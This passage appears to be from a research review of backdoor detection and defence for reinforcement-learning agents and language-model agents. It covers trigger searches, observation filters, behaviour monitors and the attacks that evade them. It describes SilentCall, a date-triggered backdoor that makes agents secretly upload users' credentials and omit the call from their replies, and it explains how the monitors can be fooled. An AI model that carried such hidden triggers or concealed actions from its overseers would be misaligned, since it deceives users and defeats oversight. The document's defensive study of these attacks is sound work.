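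Later results were worse even for targeted attacks. In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) scored how well restored triggers matched the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Neural Cleanse scored 0.30 on Breakout and 0.27 on Pong. Kiourti and colleagues had judged Neural Cleanse's success by eye on one agent, which may explain the difference.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to set off the backdoor

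Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, designed a detector for backdoors that an opponent's moves set off. They noticed that an agent in its losing mode does badly even if its opponent stands still, although the damage takes a few dozen steps to show. Their method trains a new opponent against the suspect, whose policy stays fixed:

1. **Performing.** The opponent acts for 40 steps in the ant race or 10 in the humanoid games. At each step, its reward is the suspect's reward with the sign reversed.
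2. **Observing.** The opponent then stays idle for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards.
3. **Scoring.** If the suspect collapses, the opponent receives a reward of 1,000. If not, it receives −1,000.
4. **Learning.** The opponent updates its policy with PPO and tries again.

A humanoid counts as collapsed if it falls. Ants are more stable, so the defender first records the suspect's total reward in 500 runs against an idle opponent. An ant counts as collapsed if its loss is roughly four standard deviations from the median of those runs.

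The idle phase helps distinguish a backdoor from ordinary defeat, because a strong opponent can beat a clean agent by playing well but not while standing still. The distinction isn't perfect, since the opponent can leave the agent off balance before the idle phase begins.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 honest agents for each game, using 500 random seeds to set the starting conditions. The search found a trigger in at least 11.6% of runs against backdoored ants and at least 36.6% against backdoored humanoids. It found none in honest agents. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that an agent is honest. A run can miss a backdoor because the agents' starting positions affect whether it activates, and because the opponent's training may settle on moves that don't activate it. The defender therefore repeats the search with different seeds and flags the agent if any run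 succeeds.

If runs are independent, a defender needs 38 of them for a 99% chance of finding the trigger when each succeeds 11.6% of the time, and 11 when each succeeds 36.6% of the time. The paper reports that three seeds were enough to detect every backdoored agent, but three runs at 11.6% would detect only 31%, so a cautious defender should plan for more. A search of 1,000 training rounds took between two and three hours on one graphics card.

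The result for honest agents is less reassuring than it looks, because all the backdoored agents had recurrent networks, while the honest agents in three of the four games had no memory. An agent without memory can't stay in a losing mode after the opponent has stopped moving, so these agents were easy to identify as honest. Honest agents with recurrent networks would have been a better control.

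Once the search has found a trigger, Guo and colleagues use it to retrain the agent. They take recorded games in which the trigger made the agent fail, try alternatives to each bad action in the environment, and replace it with one that leads to a higher return. The agent then learns to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal ones. This retraining raised the agent's win rate against the trigger by at least 3% more than fine-tuning on normal games, which BackdooRL's developers had tried. The moves found by the search often looked different from the real trigger, but retraining on them still helped.

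### BIRD: following the agent's own value estimates

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also handles triggers that appear as patches in the agent's observations. It assumes that the defender has a clean environment and both of the agent's networks, the policy network and the value network. An attacker who forges rewards trains the value network to assign high values to triggered states. BIRD therefore searches for a change to the observation that maximizes the agent's value estimate, penalizing large or scattered changes.

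BIRD then adds this change to every observation and measures the rewards the environment really gives. For an honest agent, the change should help or do nothing. For a backdoored one, the estimated value rises but the real reward collapses. The test is

φ = (average reward with the change − average reward without it) / largest possible difference in reward,

and BIRD flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower.

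For each of nine combinations of task and attack, Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored and five clean agents. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged agents that have a backdoor with the share of backdoored agents that the detector catches. BIRD scored 1.0 on a StarCraft team and 0.91 on Q\*bert, but only 0.67 on You Shall Not Pass. A detector that flagged all ten agents would also score 0.67. The attack in that game, BackdooRL, uses an opponent's behaviour as the trigger and trains its victim by imitation, so the value network may not have learned to rate triggered states highly.

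Chen and colleagues first tried to remove the backdoor by retraining agents with the restored trigger and genuine rewards. The agents learned to ignore the restored trigger but often still responded to the real one, which looked somewhat different. However, the two triggers activated many of the same neurons, so BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the restored trigger. It then retrains the whole policy while limiting changes to its normal behaviour.

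| Task | No trigger, original agent | Trigger, original agent | Trigger, after ordinary fine-tuning | Trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (score) | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 |
| Q\*bert (score) | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| StarCraft team, COMA algorithm (wins) | 93.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass (wins) | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |

When retrained without the reset, the StarCraft team won only 6.7% of triggered games. In most of these tasks, BIRD had little effect on performance when the trigger was absent.

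The search should work less well when an attack doesn't inflate the value of triggered states. In theory, SleeperNets keeps that value at or below 1, even when normal states have much higher values. Daze doesn't falsify rewards, and an attacker who edits a trained policy can leave the value network unchanged. *Plan2Cleanse* used the SleeperNets procedure to plant backdoors in Atari agents, and BIRD's retraining still did well against them. When the trigger appeared in a quarter of the states, retraining raised the Pong agent's score from 0.03 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The search can therefore still work against an attack that isn't expected to inflate these values, at least when the trigger is a small patch.

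### SHINE: learning from failures

SHINE needs episodes in which the attacker has already used the trigger, but it doesn't need a clean environment or a value network. Yuan and colleagues argue that a clean copy of an environment such as a city's traffic is hard to build, so a defender may have to learn from one attack to prevent the next.

SHINE narrows down the cause of failure in two stages. It first trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its steps, and uses the model to find which steps mattered most in the episodes that went badly. It then looks for a mask that hides as much of the observations at those steps as possible without changing the agent's actions. What the mask leaves visible is the likely trigger. For image patches, SHINE discards any candidate that covers more than a set share of the observation, such as 5%.

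SHINE then retrains the agent in the environment where it operates, while limiting changes to its behaviour in states that appear clean. Yuan and colleagues report that 20 failed episodes were enough to identify a trigger. The restored patches scored above 0.99 for similarity on three Atari games. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rate under attack rose from 17.9% to 48.2%, compared with 27.8% after retraining without identifying the trigger.

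SHINE does not determine whether an agent has a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying it to any agent, since it changed the performance of agents without backdoors very little. They also prove that the retraining objective can improve performance under attack while limiting how much performance drops in clean conditions, but that limit depends on correctly identifying clean states.

These results need independent confirmation. Plan2Cleanse reports that SHINE's official code did not reach the published performance on Atari games, even after several emails with SHINE's first author.

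### Signatures shared by backdoored agents

A defender can also detect backdoored agents by what they have in common, without reconstructing each trigger. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) look for discrepancies in how a policy evaluates observations when it chooses an action. They turn these into features for a meta-classifier, a second model that learns from agents labelled as clean or backdoored and estimates the probability that a new agent has a backdoor.

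On benchmarks from IARPA's detection programme, Acharya and colleagues report reliable detection in new environments and with modified network designs, which matters because a buyer can't train hundreds of example agents for every task. The approach also works when the trigger doesn't reduce reward. Its weakness is that the classifier learns from known attacks, and a backdoor planted in a new way might leave a different signature.

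### Plan2Cleanse: searching with a planning tree

PolicyCleanse has to train a new network for each search. *Plan2Cleanse* instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play board games. Each node in the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is a move the opponent could make. The search repeats the following steps:

1. Follow promising branches to a state that needs more exploration.
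2. Pick a new move for the opponent, either at random or from the region around the best move tried there so far. That region contains every move that is closer to the best one than to any other move already tried.
3. Simulate the suspect's response and the next few steps, and add up the reward it loses.
4. Pass the largest loss back up the tree, so that later tries concentrate on the moves that led to it.

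Finally, the defender replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure. The search needs a simulator but no access to the suspect agent's weights.

The tests covered two races and a simulated wireless network. In the network, the suspect agent assigns phones to base stations and sets their power, while the attacker controls one phone and sends unusual signal measurements. A trigger counts if it disconnects another user whose signal had been stable. The table shows the share of seeds for which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

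| Test | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless, backdoor responds often | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse's largest gain over PolicyCleanse was 61.4 percentage points, on wireless backdoors that rarely responded to their triggers. When the backdoor responded often, the two methods were about equal. In the ant race, random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse, so success there is weak evidence of a good search. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in agents without backdoors in any environment. It also needed fewer interactions on average. In the humanoid race, it took 46 simulated steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

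Plan2Cleanse also uses the triggers it finds to protect an agent while it runs. If an opponent's move is close to a known trigger, the planner makes small random changes to the backdoored policy's next action, simulates the resulting alternatives, and carries out the one with the highest predicted return. If no known trigger is close, the agent acts as usual. The policy's weights don't change.

In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, while retraining with PolicyCleanse raised it to 39.7%. An honest agent won only 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from the planner improving the agent's play rather than neutralising the backdoor. Giving the honest agent the same planner would have separated the two effects. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

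Each replanned move in the races took about 2,000 simulated steps, which could be too slow for a real robot. The wireless controller needed about 50 steps and took 26 milliseconds on average, which was fast enough for its task. The planner also needs a reasonably accurate simulator, and it can't respond to a trigger that the earlier search missed.

### When the trigger costs little reward

PolicyCleanse, BIRD and the main version of Plan2Cleanse all assume that a trigger causes a fall in reward or a visible failure. SHINE similarly starts from failed episodes. But an attacker may only want the agent to take a particular action, as Rathbun and colleagues assume in SleeperNets. If that action leaks information without changing the task reward, the reward cannot guide a search for the trigger.

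BIRD can also miss a backdoor that causes only moderate losses. An agent that lost half of the largest possible difference in reward would have a φ of −0.5, well short of BIRD's threshold. Chen and colleagues chose this strict threshold to avoid false alarms and assumed that both honest and backdoored agents perform almost perfectly without a trigger. BIRD's poor result against BLAST suggests that it can also miss an agent that does damage by misleading its teammates.

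Attackers who know about a detector can adapt to it. Guo and colleagues built a version of BackdooRL that makes the victim fail more slowly, and PolicyCleanse did not find its trigger within 5,000 rounds. However, the victim took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. In three of the four games, the victim lost hardly more often than an agent without a backdoor. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers would have little reason to use this version. That holds for an attacker who wants to win games, but one who needs only a single harmful action may not have to weaken the attack to avoid detection.

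A defender can replace the task reward with a score for other harms. *Plan2Cleanse* already does this when it counts a humanoid's fall or a lost connection as a failure. The same search could score leaked data or entry into a forbidden area, but it would find only the harms included in the score.

For Atari games, Plan2Cleanse looks for changes in action instead. It covers one small square of the screen at a time and records which square changes the agent's action when covered. With four trigger patterns, the correct square received between 70% and 94% of the votes. This would also work for a harmless-looking target action, but only on screens that already contain the trigger.

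A search that doesn't include the kind of change the attacker used will miss the trigger, even if the trigger causes a large loss. Ashcraft and Karra argued that triggers native to the environment are harder to detect, even for a person inspecting the data. For example, a cross of lava squares could be a trigger that leads an agent into the lava. A defender who only adds patches to the screen or varies an opponent's moves won't find it, because neither change rearranges the lava.

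*PolicyGuard* reports a more general failure, with both Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse scoring close to 0.5 on attacks it calls "hard-coded" (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But *PolicyGuard* proposes a competing defence, and it tests whether methods can pick out individual triggered steps, which is a different task from deciding whether an agent has a backdoor. The result still casts doubt on how far the perfect detection in the original PolicyCleanse tests would carry over to other attacks.

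### When an honest agent fails the test

A search for inputs that make an agent perform badly may also find weaknesses that nobody planted. PolicyCleanse trains its opponents in much the same way as Gleave and colleagues trained theirs, which beat agents without backdoors by behaving strangely. The idle phase rules out weaknesses that last only as long as the strange behaviour does, but it doesn't rule out cases where an agent without a backdoor loses its balance and can't recover.

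Guo et al. and Plan2Cleanse both found that recovered triggers were closer to the real ones than normal moves were. In the humanoid race, the average distance from the real trigger was 2.5 for recovered triggers and 3.7 for normal moves. This suggests that the searches found the planted backdoors rather than unrelated weaknesses, but a buyer can't make this comparison without knowing the real trigger.

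A buyer can instead try the recovered trigger on an honestly trained agent, if one is available. If that agent also fails, the buyer still has reason to reject or retrain the suspect agent, but little evidence that the supplier tampered with it.

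## Filtering observations and watching actions at run time

A buyer who can't tell whether a policy has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. Software around the policy can clean each observation before the policy receives it, or check how the policy responds before the agent acts. The buyer doesn't have to find the trigger or retrain the policy.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

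Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a filter based on how normal observations vary. The numbers in an observation usually follow patterns. On a game screen, some pixels never change and others change only together with their neighbours. The filter removes whatever breaks these patterns, so the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. It works as follows:

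1. Run the suspect policy in an environment without triggers and record what it observes.
2. Subtract the average observation and compute the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a direction in which observations can vary, and its eigenvalue, λ, is the amount of variation in that direction.
4. Keep the d directions with the most variation. Together they form the "safe subspace".
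5. Project every new observation onto this subspace, which discards its component in all other directions, and give the result to the policy.

Suppose a robot has two speed sensors that normally agree. Relative to each sensor's mean, the clean readings are (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). All the variation is in the direction (1, 1), which has an eigenvalue of 5, while (1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0. If the defender keeps only the first direction, the filter replaces each reading with the average of the two. The table shows what happens to three triggers when the true reading is (2, 2).

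| Trigger added | Reading with trigger | After projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | Trigger removed |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | Trigger unchanged |
| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | Trigger partly removed |

If the attacker has taught the policy to misbehave at (3, 3), the last two triggers still work.

### The guarantee and its cost

Bharti and colleagues prove a guarantee for triggers that lie entirely outside the safe subspace. They assume that the backdoored policy is optimal without the trigger, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the distance between two observations. With high probability, the filtered policy's return under attack is then below the best clean return by at most

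L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε.

Here D is the number of values in an observation and γ is the discount factor. The first term is the cost of discarding directions that contain some real information, and more data can't reduce it. The second term, ε, is the loss from estimating the subspace from a limited sample. To bring this loss down to ε, the defender needs a number of clean interactions of order

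D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

The full expression also grows as the gap between λ_d and λ_{d+1} shrinks, because a small sample can't reliably separate directions with similar amounts of variation.

The proof compares policies in three steps. Filtering with the true subspace lowers the return in the clean environment by at most the first term. Adding the trigger does not lower it further, because the trigger's projection onto that subspace is zero. Replacing the true subspace with the estimated one lowers the return by at most ε.

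The guarantee is too loose to tell a defender how much data to collect. A Breakout state made of four 84×84 images has D = 28,224. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 2.8 trillion interactions, ignoring constant factors. The first term is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01, since otherwise the permitted loss exceeds the largest possible return.

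### Projection in Atari games

In practice, far less data can be enough. Bharti and colleagues report good results on two Atari games. In a version of Boxing where the policy reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, the trigger wrote 255 into a byte that is otherwise always 0, which fits their assumption exactly. In Breakout, the trigger was a white 3×3 patch.

Vyas and colleagues repeated the Breakout test in 2024 with 32,768 clean samples. When the filter kept 20,000 directions, it removed the patch and preserved the agent's score. It failed against their missing-brick trigger, even when they varied the amount of data and the number of directions. The filter also took several days to run, which was longer than it took to train the agent.

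Yu and colleagues, who developed the competing defence BehaviorGuard, got worse results even with a patch trigger. Projection raised the triggered Breakout score from 33 to 221 but lowered the normal score from 445 to 212. In Seaquest, the normal score fell from 1,663 to 902. Their timing tests gave the filter only ten clean episodes. If the performance tests did the same, a poor estimate of the subspace may explain part of the loss.

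### Projection in radio networks

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi et al., 2026) applies the filter to programs that operators may buy from outside vendors to control mobile phone networks. The policy receives eight measurements, such as signal strength and download speed, at each of 20 time steps, for 160 numbers in total. The filter keeps 20 directions and discards the rest. The paper also adds an alarm for observations whose discarded part is larger than that of 99% of clean observations, so about 1% of clean observations should set it off.

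They tested adapted versions of TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept on recorded network data. When they confined the trigger to directions outside the safe subspace, the filter recovered all of the lost return, which follows almost directly from the set-up. They then let the trigger alter signals the policy normally relies on, and measured how much of the trigger lay outside the subspace. The trigger (2, 0) in the two-sensor example is 71% outside by this measure.

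| Attack | Trigger outside the subspace | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The alarm did little better than guessing on the last three attacks. The autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild clean observations, did much better, probably because it can learn patterns that a projection cannot represent.

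These tests are a weak measure of how much useful information the filters preserve. The policy only chooses between maintaining service and degrading it, so it could make the right choice even if a filter destroyed most of the observation. Projection recovered all of the return even with a subspace estimated from only eight clean samples.

### Predicting the next observation

A defender can also check whether each observation follows from earlier ones. *Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict each state from the previous state and action. If the observed state is too far from the prediction, the policy receives the prediction instead. This could detect a trigger that looks normal by itself but appears too suddenly.

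A small prediction error can make a policy choose a very different action, so the network learns to predict states that are accurate and lead the policy to the same action as the real state would. Training it took 50,000 clean samples and access to the policy's outputs.

The only test used a targeted attack on Hopper. The better-trained of two agents normally earned a return of 2,994. When the trigger appeared on one step in every 20, the agent's return fell to 998, and the defence raised it to 3,113. When the trigger appeared on two consecutive steps in every 20, the return was 64 without the defence and 3,085 with it. With a network trained only for accurate prediction, the return in the second case was 679. Chen and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates.

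Longer triggers should be harder to handle, because after the first replacement the network has to predict from its own earlier predictions. The method could also be dangerous when an unexpected observation is real and important. If a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, a car's defence might replace the image with a predicted one that showed an empty road.

### Watching how the policy responds

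A monitor can look for unusual responses from the agent instead of unusual observations. Vyas and colleagues track neuron activity in the policy network, BehaviorGuard tracks action probabilities, and PolicyGuard uses only the states and the actions taken. Their detection rates come from different tasks, so they don't show which method works best.

| Monitor | Access needed | Clean data | Detected | False alarms | Attack in this test |
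|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Neuron activity | 10,000 episodes | 92% of episodes | 3% of episodes | Cross of lava squares |
| Yu and colleagues | Action probabilities | 1,000 episodes in Atari timing tests | 88–92% of episodes | 1% of episodes | BackdooRL, three games |
| *PolicyGuard* | States and actions | 20,000 episodes | 75–80% of steps | 10% of steps | Q-Incept, two games |

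Vyas and colleagues record each monitored neuron's activity in clean episodes and treat the 2nd to 98th percentile as its normal range. They flag an episode if too many values fall outside these ranges. The trigger was a natural arrangement of lava squares, so the result suggests that a backdoor can leave traces inside the network even when the observation looks ordinary.

The evidence comes from a single backdoored agent, and the published rates are from the best of many settings. A defender without triggered episodes couldn't have known which setting was best. The method also classifies whole episodes, so the alarm might come after the agent has stepped into the lava. Even a 3% false alarm rate can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the monitor would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one.

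**Action probabilities.** BehaviorGuard scores each step by

½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability the policy now gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. For example, if an action's probability averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a jump to 0.45 adds 8 to the score. When the score stays above the 95th percentile of clean scores for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the policy's action half of the time. The replacement is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

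Yu and colleagues tested this method on TrojDRL, BackdooRL and MARNet, and on attacks with limited rewards or triggers spread over several steps. Across four Atari games, its detection AUC was above 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. In Breakout, the agent's game score with the trigger present rose from 33 to 518, compared with its normal 445. Calibration took about 19 minutes, and monitoring added only a few minutes to 1,000 episodes.

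The defended agent did better than the original agent did without a trigger, so the replacement actions probably did more than suppress the backdoor. Repeating old actions may work in a game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but the action a car took 40 seconds into an earlier trip is a poor guide to what it should do now. BehaviorGuard also compares action probabilities with averages over whole runs, so it might not distinguish braking for a trigger from braking for a red light.

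Yu and colleagues observed that backdoored policies behave slightly differently even without a trigger, but this is harder for a buyer to use. Runs of the suspect policy without the trigger would already contain this difference, and the buyer rarely has runs of a backdoor-free policy to compare them with.

**States and actions.** *PolicyGuard* fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to the clean episodes. The uncertainty is higher for behaviour unlike the clean data. The model needs complete episodes, so to judge the current step, the monitor joins the history so far to each of many recorded episode endings and averages the uncertainties.

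The AUC averaged 0.856 for TrojDRL on three Atari games and 0.859 for BackdooRL on four two-player games. It was slightly higher, at 0.868 and 0.878, when the attacker hid a separate malicious policy behind an ordinary "if" statement in the agent's code. The paper's proof that triggered steps receive higher uncertainty scores assumes that these steps lie farther from the clean data, which is the main point in doubt.

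A 10% false alarm rate would interrupt a 1,000-step task about 100 times. An operator could instead wait for three alarms within four steps before interrupting. If errors at different steps were independent, this would catch about 74% of triggered sequences and reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.4%. Real errors probably cluster, so the gain would be smaller. *PolicyGuard* also doesn't provide a way to choose a safe action after an alarm, which may be the harder problem in a moving car.

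### Attackers who expect a defence

Later attacks have defeated several of these defences. Rathbun and colleagues (2025) tested projection on Q\*bert. Against an ordinary patch, the filter cut the attack's success rate to 18% while the agent's return stayed high. Against an attacker who had prepared for the filter, every setting either let the attack succeed or left the agent unable to play. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that BIRD also falls short against attacks like theirs.

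Yu and colleagues found that BIRD and SHINE protected agents less well when attackers kept forged rewards within the normal range. BIRD recovered 88% of the lost performance under ordinary attacks but only 64% under these. SHINE's figure fell from 107% to 72%, where a figure above 100% means the agent ended up better than it started. BehaviorGuard recovered 109%, but those attackers weren't trying to evade it. Yu and colleagues leave that test to future work.

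*PolicyGuard* tests its monitor against attackers who know about it and make the malicious actions resemble normal ones. In two games, these attackers failed to implant a working backdoor at poisoning rates of up to 40%. At higher rates the backdoor began to work, but the agent's normal performance dropped and the monitor's uncertainty scores rose. The results are encouraging, but they cover only one way of evading the monitor.

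### When clean data or unusual triggers are missing

All of these defences assume that the defender has clean data. A car's owner might get it by driving for a few days on a private track. The assumption fails if the simulator is malicious and the buyer records the "clean" episodes in it. For instance, a simulator altered for the Daze attack would sometimes show the trigger, so the recordings could teach a filter or monitor to treat the trigger as normal.

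Uddin and colleagues tested such contamination and found that the return recovered from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero when 10% of the data used to estimate the subspace contained triggers that overlapped normal signals. Triggers confined to directions outside the clean subspace did not cause this drop. A buyer can avoid the problem by recording data on the real robot or in another supplier's simulator, but ordinary differences between the two settings may cause false alarms.

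Projection also assumes that triggers look different from normal observations, which is not true of natural triggers. The sequence of jobs that triggers the cloud scheduler's backdoor consists of ordinary values, so a filter that handles one observation at a time has nothing to remove. Monitoring the policy's response is more promising, as the lava test suggests, but only if the backdoor stays inactive while the defender records clean data. For example, the three-square trigger in the Colorful Memory task would appear by chance in about 93 of 20,000 clean episodes, so the monitor could learn the malicious response as normal behaviour.

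## Detecting and removing backdoors in language-model agents

A defender can check more in a language-model agent than in an agent that plays Breakout. The Breakout agent moves its paddle without giving a reason, so a monitor can only compare its behaviour with earlier games. A language-model agent names each tool it calls, works on a task that a user has stated in words, and usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. A defender can therefore check whether an action follows from the reasoning and whether the task required it.

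Few defences use this. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes dedicated defences for agents as scarce and says that most existing ones are traditional methods, which may not work on agents. Feng and colleagues tried one that looks for unusual probabilities in the words a model writes. In their agents, the words the attacker wanted were only slightly more probable than others, and not consistently, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did.

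### Checking an agent against its own reasoning

ReAgent, the defence in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, uses the suspect model to look for contradictions in its own work. It makes two checks:

1. At each step, the model judges whether the action matches the thought that came with it.
2. When the agent finishes the task, the model reads back through its thoughts, reconstructs the instruction they seem to follow, and compares this with the user's real instruction.

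Suppose a user asks the agent to find the word "error" in a file, and a backdoor makes it delete files as well. If the agent's thoughts mention only the search, the deletion contradicts them and the step-by-step check should catch it. If the thoughts also mention the deletion, the reconstructed instruction will include a deletion the user never asked for, but by then the files will already be gone.

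The researchers tested ReAgent on agents after poisoning half of their training data. The word "sneaker" made a shopping agent buy Adidas, "update" made a database agent delete rows, and ".txt" made an operating-system agent delete text files. The table shows how often the malicious behaviour escaped detection, as a range across GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Missed, backdoor in actions only | Missed, backdoor in thoughts and actions | False alarms |
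|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

Rewording the user's request before the agent saw it was much less effective, and 46% to 99% of attacks still succeeded. A defender can't remove a trigger such as "sneaker" without changing what the user asked for.

The Adidas backdoor is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning can match its actions even when the backdoor influences both. The agent plans to buy Adidas sneakers and buys them, which satisfies the user's request. A clean agent would have considered every brand, but nothing in the backdoored agent's record contradicts the request. ReAgent sometimes detected that "Adidas" appeared in the reconstructed instruction but not in the real one. The same sensitivity to wording causes false alarms, for example when the reconstruction contains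 "within my price range" and the user had written "below $40.00".

ReAgent also relies on a compromised model to check its own behavior accurately. An attacker who expected the check could try to train the model to approve its own malicious actions. Reese and colleagues describe an alternative called PeerGuard, in which several agents inspect one another's reasoning. PeerGuard should be harder to defeat if the agents run on models from different suppliers.

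### SilentCall: a backdoor that waits for a date

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behave normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, the agents make the tool call the user needs and add another that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker, who is the model's publisher.

The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands. They made two copies of each: a clean one with a date before 2026, and a poisoned one with a date in 2026 and an extra upload command. They left the assistant's later replies unchanged, so the poisoned copies never mentioned the upload. They trained on both versions of 3,181 conversations and tested on different ones.

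Six backdoored models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, made the hidden call on 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of other requests. At the normal setting, none of their replies mentioned the call. The original models, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of replies, so the training data caused the backdoored models to omit it. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded the hidden call barely changed how often the models made it.

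A tester could expose this backdoor by setting the clock forward, but only if they thought to do so. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that the trigger could instead be a region, an account or a topic.

### How much poisoned data SilentCall needs

In 161 training runs on the smaller model, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and runs in which 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data also failed. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

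Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data. Their evidence covers a fairly narrow range, since the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest. The figure of 750 poisoned examples is also not a general minimum, because Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents leaked information reliably after training on 100. A date may be a harder trigger to learn, because the triggered and clean conversations differ only in the year until the hidden call.

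Clean examples also taught the model when not to make the hidden call. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Success rates also varied by chance. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples produced rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their training losses were nearly identical, so a developer who unknowingly trained on such data could not tell from the loss whether the training had planted a backdoor.

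### Why benchmarks miss it

The researchers tested the models on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The larger backdoored models averaged within a point of the original. The smaller ones scored about six points below it, but a model trained only on the clean conversations scored even lower.

Some scores did differ. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the larger model scored 84.6 after poisoned training and 92.3 after clean training. But the researchers trained only one clean model of each size, so they could not rule out chance, and other safety tests showed no gap or favoured the poisoned model. The backdoor stays inactive in safety tests, as in ordinary test runs, if no question contains the trigger.

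### Three ways to catch SilentCall

| Method | Backdoored models | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | Caught all 3,181 hidden calls | Flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Sampling at high temperature | Hidden call on 2.1–4.1% of untriggered prompts; flagged all six models | No hidden calls in 12,000 samples |
| Auditing weights | Weights shifted 1.46 to 2.20 times as much as in the clean model | One clean model of each size |

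**Monitoring tool calls.** A small classifier labels each call safe, warning or critical before it runs. A language model then checks the conversation behind each critical call to determine whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone caught every hidden call but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. The recommended second model reduced this to 1.73% and added an average of about half a second per call. At that rate, an agent that made 200 legitimate calls a day would still set off three or four false alarms.

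The 100% detection rate covers only one malicious command, repeated in thousands of conversations. The classifier had never seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but uploading credentials to an outside server is obviously suspicious. Even so, the smallest second model the researchers tried missed two uploads, both when the user was already asking about cloud storage credentials. A leak disguised as a routine search, as in Back-Reveal, would probably be harder to catch. Pallakonda and colleagues note that several existing filters failed to stop that attack.

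**Sampling at high temperature.** Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At high settings, the hidden call depends less on the trigger and sometimes appears without it. The defender runs many ordinary prompts at a temperature of 2.0 and checks the outputs for the hidden call.

In this test, the researchers already knew the command they were searching for, but a real defender would have to recognise an unknown one. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using the monitor's classifier for this but did not test it. This could be difficult because, at this temperature, the classifier raises several false alarms on legitimate calls for every hidden call.

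**Auditing weights.** The defender trains a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model, then measures how far each model's weights have moved from those of the original model. The measure used is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when their ranges do not overlap.

The backdoored models had moved further at both sizes, but they had also trained for about twice as many steps. When the researchers compared models after nearly equal numbers of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 for the smaller model and 1.25 for the larger. The larger model's ratio is below the researchers' proposed threshold of 1.3, although they could still distinguish the backdoored version from the clean one by comparing activity inside the models. They had only one clean model per size, so they could not measure how much honest training runs differ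 from one another. The publisher could also misstate the training recipe.

### Training on clean data

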